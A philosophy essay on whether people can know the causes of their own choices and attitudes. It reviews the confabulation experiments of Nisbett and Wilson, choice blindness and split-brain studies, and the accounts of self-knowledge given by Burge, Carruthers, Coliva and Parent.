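It is unclear how wrong the shoppers were. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that they may have looked from left to right and put off choosing until they had seen everything. Suppose a shopper handled the fourth pair last and chose it because it felt the smoothest to her. If she gives that as her reason, she is right about one cause of her choice, and her mistake is to deny that position was another. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may often have been right that something else mattered more than position, and that some may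 have denied its effect to avoid looking silly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people overlook causes, but weaker evidence that the reasons they give are false.

In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as "Name a detergent." Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were expected to think of Tide. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the target answers from 10 to 20 per cent, but hardly anyone mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. Students said instead that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

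These figures don't reveal which students were wrong. If the word pairs only added target answers and never prevented any, then the share of those answers that depended on the pairs was

(20 − 10) / 20 = 0.5.

So about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway. A student who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it may well have been one of them.

People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the description, 86 per cent said it increased the passage's emotional impact, but students who read a version without it reported being just as moved.

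### Are people better than observers?

Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee at her interview or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how the details had affected her ratings. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings.

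The results below are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports compared with the actual effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy with clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, since everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. On the other three qualities, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the truth but closely matched the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people. They propose that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This supports Ryle's view of self-knowledge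 as it applies to the causes of judgments.

However, the "actual effects" are differences between group averages. Even if the spilled coffee lowered the average rating, a particular reader who said it didn't affect her may have been right. Critics soon reanalysed the data, objected to the statistical tests and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner called the original review selective and argued that the experiments didn't rule out demand characteristics, which are cues that let participants guess what an experimenter expects.

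Adair and Spinner also rightly questioned the comparison with observers. If two people say that the street is wet because it rained, and one of them watched the rain fall, their agreement doesn't show that she saw nothing, but at most that her answer doesn't prove she saw the rain.

Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments are a poor guide to how often people are wrong in general. But the two psychologists were no better at predicting what would influence the participants than the participants were at reporting it. In later work, first circulated in 2023, Adam Morris and colleagues estimated from people's choices how much weight they gave to each feature of the options, and found that people could often report these weights fairly accurately.

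### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) devised a way to detect when people give false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, in some rounds, asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a hidden card and a movement of his sleeve to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

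Participants noticed the change at once in only 46 of 354 switched rounds (13 per cent). Counting people who said later that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. Participants noticed more often if they had been free to take their time over the choice, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Judges who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others.

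Some of these explanations must be false. A participant who chose a blonde woman and then says he chose her for her dark hair can't be describing what attracted him. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many, such as a nice nose, could have applied to either face and were too general to classify. So participants had not always lost track of their real reasons, but they often took new ones from the photograph in front of them.

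Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switch but were embarrassed to mention it. The effect also extends beyond faces. When experimenters secretly switched samples of jam or tea, participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with bitter grapefruit. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present this method, which they call choice blindness, as a way to continue work that psychologists had often cited but no longer pursued.

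In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had made some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the switches. The interviewer may have helped them recall something about their choice that they would otherwise have missed, or may only have helped them remember the face better. In either case, people who miss a switch under ordinary conditions can detect it if they attend more carefully to what they did.

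### Split-brain patients

Some of the most striking confabulations come from epilepsy patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of the brain, as a treatment. In these patients, the left half usually controls speech and the right hand and receives visual input from the right side of the visual field, while the right half controls the left hand and receives input from the left side.

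In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They briefly showed him a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, which goes with snow. But the half of his brain that could speak had not seen the snow. When they asked about his choices, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

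P.S. was right about the claw and about which pictures he had pointed to, but wrong about why his left hand had chosen the shovel. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", a system that makes sense of a person's behaviour using whatever information it has.

Few people have had this operation, so we can't infer from their mistakes how often healthy people confabulate. Burge could also say that the operation interfered with the abilities that self-knowledge depends on. But P.S. explained his choice of the shovel sensibly, given what he could report having seen. He didn't realise he was missing a piece of information, just as the shoppers didn't realise that position mattered.

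### Thinking aloud

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that psychologists were treating very different kinds of verbal report alike. On their account, people can say what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds a small amount of information for immediate use. People can't report a process that never reaches short-term memory, so they have to guess when asked about it. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended asking people to say their thoughts aloud as they work, without explaining them.

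Suppose a girl multiplies 36 by 24 aloud, saying "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two" and continuing until she reaches 864. An experimenter can check her report against the steps the multiplication requires, the time she takes and any mistakes she makes. If he asks her to justify each step, she may start thinking about things she would otherwise have ignored and work differently as a result. If he waits until the next day to ask how she did it, she may describe how people generally multiply instead of what she did.

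Nisbett and Wilson agree that delay makes reports worse, because people forget what was there and fill the gap with stock explanations. They say their experiments show only that people can't answer accurately a few seconds or minutes afterwards. They add that someone trained in introspection and interrupted at the right moment might do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way of learning about mental states that are happening now or have only just passed, so explaining yesterday's decision is not introspection in this sense.

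Even when people report their thoughts as they occur, they may not know what caused them. A shopper thinking aloud might say, "This one's a bit rough, that's nicer, this last one feels best." She could report each thought accurately without knowing that the last pair felt best because of its position.

Norman Maier's 1931 experiment also shows that the thoughts people report may not be what caused their behavior. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and made it a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when pressed. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which was a useless hint, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped. One participant,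 a psychology professor, reported a vision of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson don't doubt that he had the vision, but they deny that he solved the problem by having it.

### What did people get wrong?

Most of these mistakes are about causes, but two other experiments that Nisbett and Wilson review also involve mistakes about attitudes. George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing pupils to integrate schools. A week or two later, a student working for the experimenters argued persistently against whatever view his discussion group held. Most of those who had supported busing now opposed it. When asked to recall their original opinions, they said, on average, that they had opposed it all along, though they knew the experimenters had their original answers and would check.

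Stuart Valins and Alice Ray studied people who were afraid of snakes. The participants heard sounds that were supposedly their own heartbeats and that never sped up at pictures of snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds described as noise, but they didn't report being any less frightened. They may have misjudged their fear, or they may have been just as frightened but more willing to put up with it.

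| Experiment | What people got wrong | What they could still report correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Stockings | The cause of a choice | Which pair they preferred |
| Detergents | The cause of a thought | Which brand they thought of |
| Switched faces | A past choice and its reasons | What they liked about the face in their hand |
| Busing | A past attitude | Their opinion now |
| Snakes | Perhaps a present attitude | What they were feeling at that moment |
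| Split brain | The cause of a movement | What they saw on the right |

None of these people was wrong about the content of a present thought. The evidence therefore does not count against Burge's 1988 account or bear on whether externalism is true.

This evidence does create difficulties for Burge's account of critical reasoning. When Anna reviewed her belief about the water, she assumed she held it because of the taste and the old pipes. If she really held it because a neighbour had frightened her, she could correctly decide that the taste was no evidence and still believe the water was unsafe. Burge can reply that she has still learned that one of her reasons is bad. But her review will do less to change her mind than he suggests.

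The busing experiment raises a question about how well preservative memory keeps attitudes. Burge allows for failures of memory, but these students were healthy and trying to be accurate. The people with the switched photographs also seem blamelessly wrong about which face they had preferred, which looks like a brute error. Burge could compare it to Kate's mistake about her mother, though, since these people were relying on what someone else handed them.

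### Carruthers's theory of self-interpretation

Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people think and want *mindreading*. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that people learn about their own attitudes by turning this ability on themselves. He accepts that they can introspect their perceptions, mental images and other experiences that resemble perception, but denies that they ever introspect a belief, desire or decision. In his view, they identify these by interpretation, so quickly and unconsciously that they don't notice doing it.

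Suppose Ruth silently says to herself, "That bridge is safe." She is aware of the words, but she might be stating what she believes, trying to calm her nerves or rehearsing what to tell Leo. On Carruthers's theory, she has to interpret the words in light of what she is doing and feeling. If she said them aloud, Leo would have to use the same method to know her attitudes. Ruth usually does better because she has more evidence, including feelings, images and silent speech that Leo can't observe.

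If this is right, people should make the same sorts of mistake about themselves as about others, especially when misleading evidence is prominent. The close match between the readers and the observers in the job application experiment fits this prediction, as do the results with the switched photographs. People should also be unable to tell by introspection when they are confabulating, because they interpret themselves all the time. A condition that damages a person's understanding of other minds should also damage her knowledge of her own attitudes. Carruthers rejects claims that schizophrenia and autism can affect one of these abilities without the other.

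Winokur (2022) places Carruthers with Alison Gopnik and Quassim Cassam among those who deny that people have both privileged and peculiar knowledge of their attitudes. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), Carruthers says that the evidence has forced defenders of introspection such as Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman to accept two methods. On their view, people sometimes know their thoughts directly and sometimes interpret themselves, and they confabulate only when interpreting.

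Carruthers's theory is simpler, but the experiments don't establish it. They show that people interpret themselves when they have to explain something whose cause is hidden, but not that they do so when deciding what to have for lunch. Better evidence would come from people who know their attitudes without any images, feelings or silent speech to interpret. In studies of everyday experience that use a beeper to interrupt people at random, some people report having had a definite thought with no words or images in it. Carruthers has to treat these reports as further interpretations, which is possible but makes his theory harder to test.

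### Causes and commitments

Coliva, in *Self-Knowing Interpreters*, accepts that people often interpret themselves but denies that they always do. She imagines a woman who sees herself pushing a cart around a supermarket and infers that she must intend to buy groceries. If asked what she was doing, the woman would have to answer "Probably shopping". Coliva thinks such a person would be a stranger to her own actions and not fully responsible for them. Carruthers can reply that normal self-interpretation is too fast for the woman to feel any such doubt. But Coliva's point is about what makes an intention the woman's own, and faster inference doesn't obviously change that.

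Coliva explains the experiments by distinguishing between the kinds of things people report. Someone who walks to the fridge knows that she wants ice cream, but she may be wrong that this desire made her get up. As Hume argued, nobody simply observes one thing causing another, and Coliva sees no reason why the mind would be an exception. People also misjudge their characters and wrongly predict that winning the lottery would make them permanently happy. These are mistakes about dispositions, meaning how a person would act or feel in various circumstances. Coliva holds that people still have first-personal knowledge of their sensations, perceptions and current thoughts, and of attitudes that are *commitments*. A person committed to a belief can't knowingly accept its opposite at the same time.

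*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related reply about the stockings. It argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding, which a person can introspect, with the psychological causes of that process. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. This is a fair correction to the claim that the shoppers' introspection failed. But when people ask "Why did you choose that one?", they often want to know the cause.

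Coliva's reply works well for reports about causes but less well for reports about attitudes. The father who sincerely says that his daughters are equally clever, but takes hard questions to the elder, may have a commitment to their equality and a disposition that conflicts with it. Coliva can then say that he is right about his commitment, though his younger daughter probably cares more about his disposition. But if every false report about an attitude turns out to concern a disposition, no experiment could count against Coliva's view.

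### Parent's infallible judgments

T. Parent accepts even more of the psychological evidence. In *Self-Reflection for the Opaque Mind* (2017), he grants that people may be ignorant of their own ordinary thoughts, and asks why anyone should bother to reflect on them. He answers that a few judgments about one's own mind are infallible, including the self-verifying judgments that Burge described.

Parent wants to add some judgments about what one is *judging* to those about what one has in mind. Since a person can judge that she judges something when she doesn't, he needs a way to rule out this error in the cases he adds. He borrows an idea from *Gulliver's Travels*, where the scholars of Lagado hold up objects instead of using words. Someone who "names" a spoon by holding one up can't fail to refer to a spoon. Parent suggests that a person might similarly ascribe a judgment to herself by using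 the judgment as its own name. If she weren't making the judgment, she would have no name for it and couldn't make the ascription.

The book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this original but sees little independent evidence that minds work this way, and Parent himself calls it an "unconfirmed posit". The reviewer also questions the easier claim about thinking. Someone who believes that John believes that Jane smokes has the words "Jane smokes" in her thought, but she may have no attitude of her own about whether Jane smokes. This shows that merely having a content in mind is a very slight mental state, which is also why it is so hard to be wrong about.

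Parent's theory is compatible with all the experiments above. A shopper who judges "I am thinking that the fourth pair is the smoothest" is thinking that, regardless of where the stockings are on the table.

### Is what survives too thin?

A critic can answer that nobody was worried about judgments about one's own current thoughts. People ask one another why they took a job, whether they still love their husbands and what they would do in an emergency. If people can be trusted only about their current thoughts, first-person authority is safe because it covers little of what others want to know.

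This objection is strong against Parent, whose infallible judgments would hardly help anyone in an ordinary conversation. It is weaker against Coliva, since people often want to know what someone currently intends or is prepared to stand by. Even Nisbett and Wilson allow for more self-knowledge than the objection suggests. They say a person knows what she is attending to and sensing, and knows her emotions, evaluations and plans at least better than observers do. She also knows her own history. In their example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect he is relying on a general idea of why people enjoy parties, but he can at least check that his six worst enemies weren't in the room.

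Everyday decisions still depend on people's reports about the causes of their feelings. Suppose a woman tells her husband she is unhappy at work because of her manager. He has good reason to believe she is unhappy. But if they turn down a job in another city because she is about to get a new manager, they are relying on what she said about the cause. She may have blamed her manager because managers often make people unhappy at work, when the real cause is her two-hour commute.
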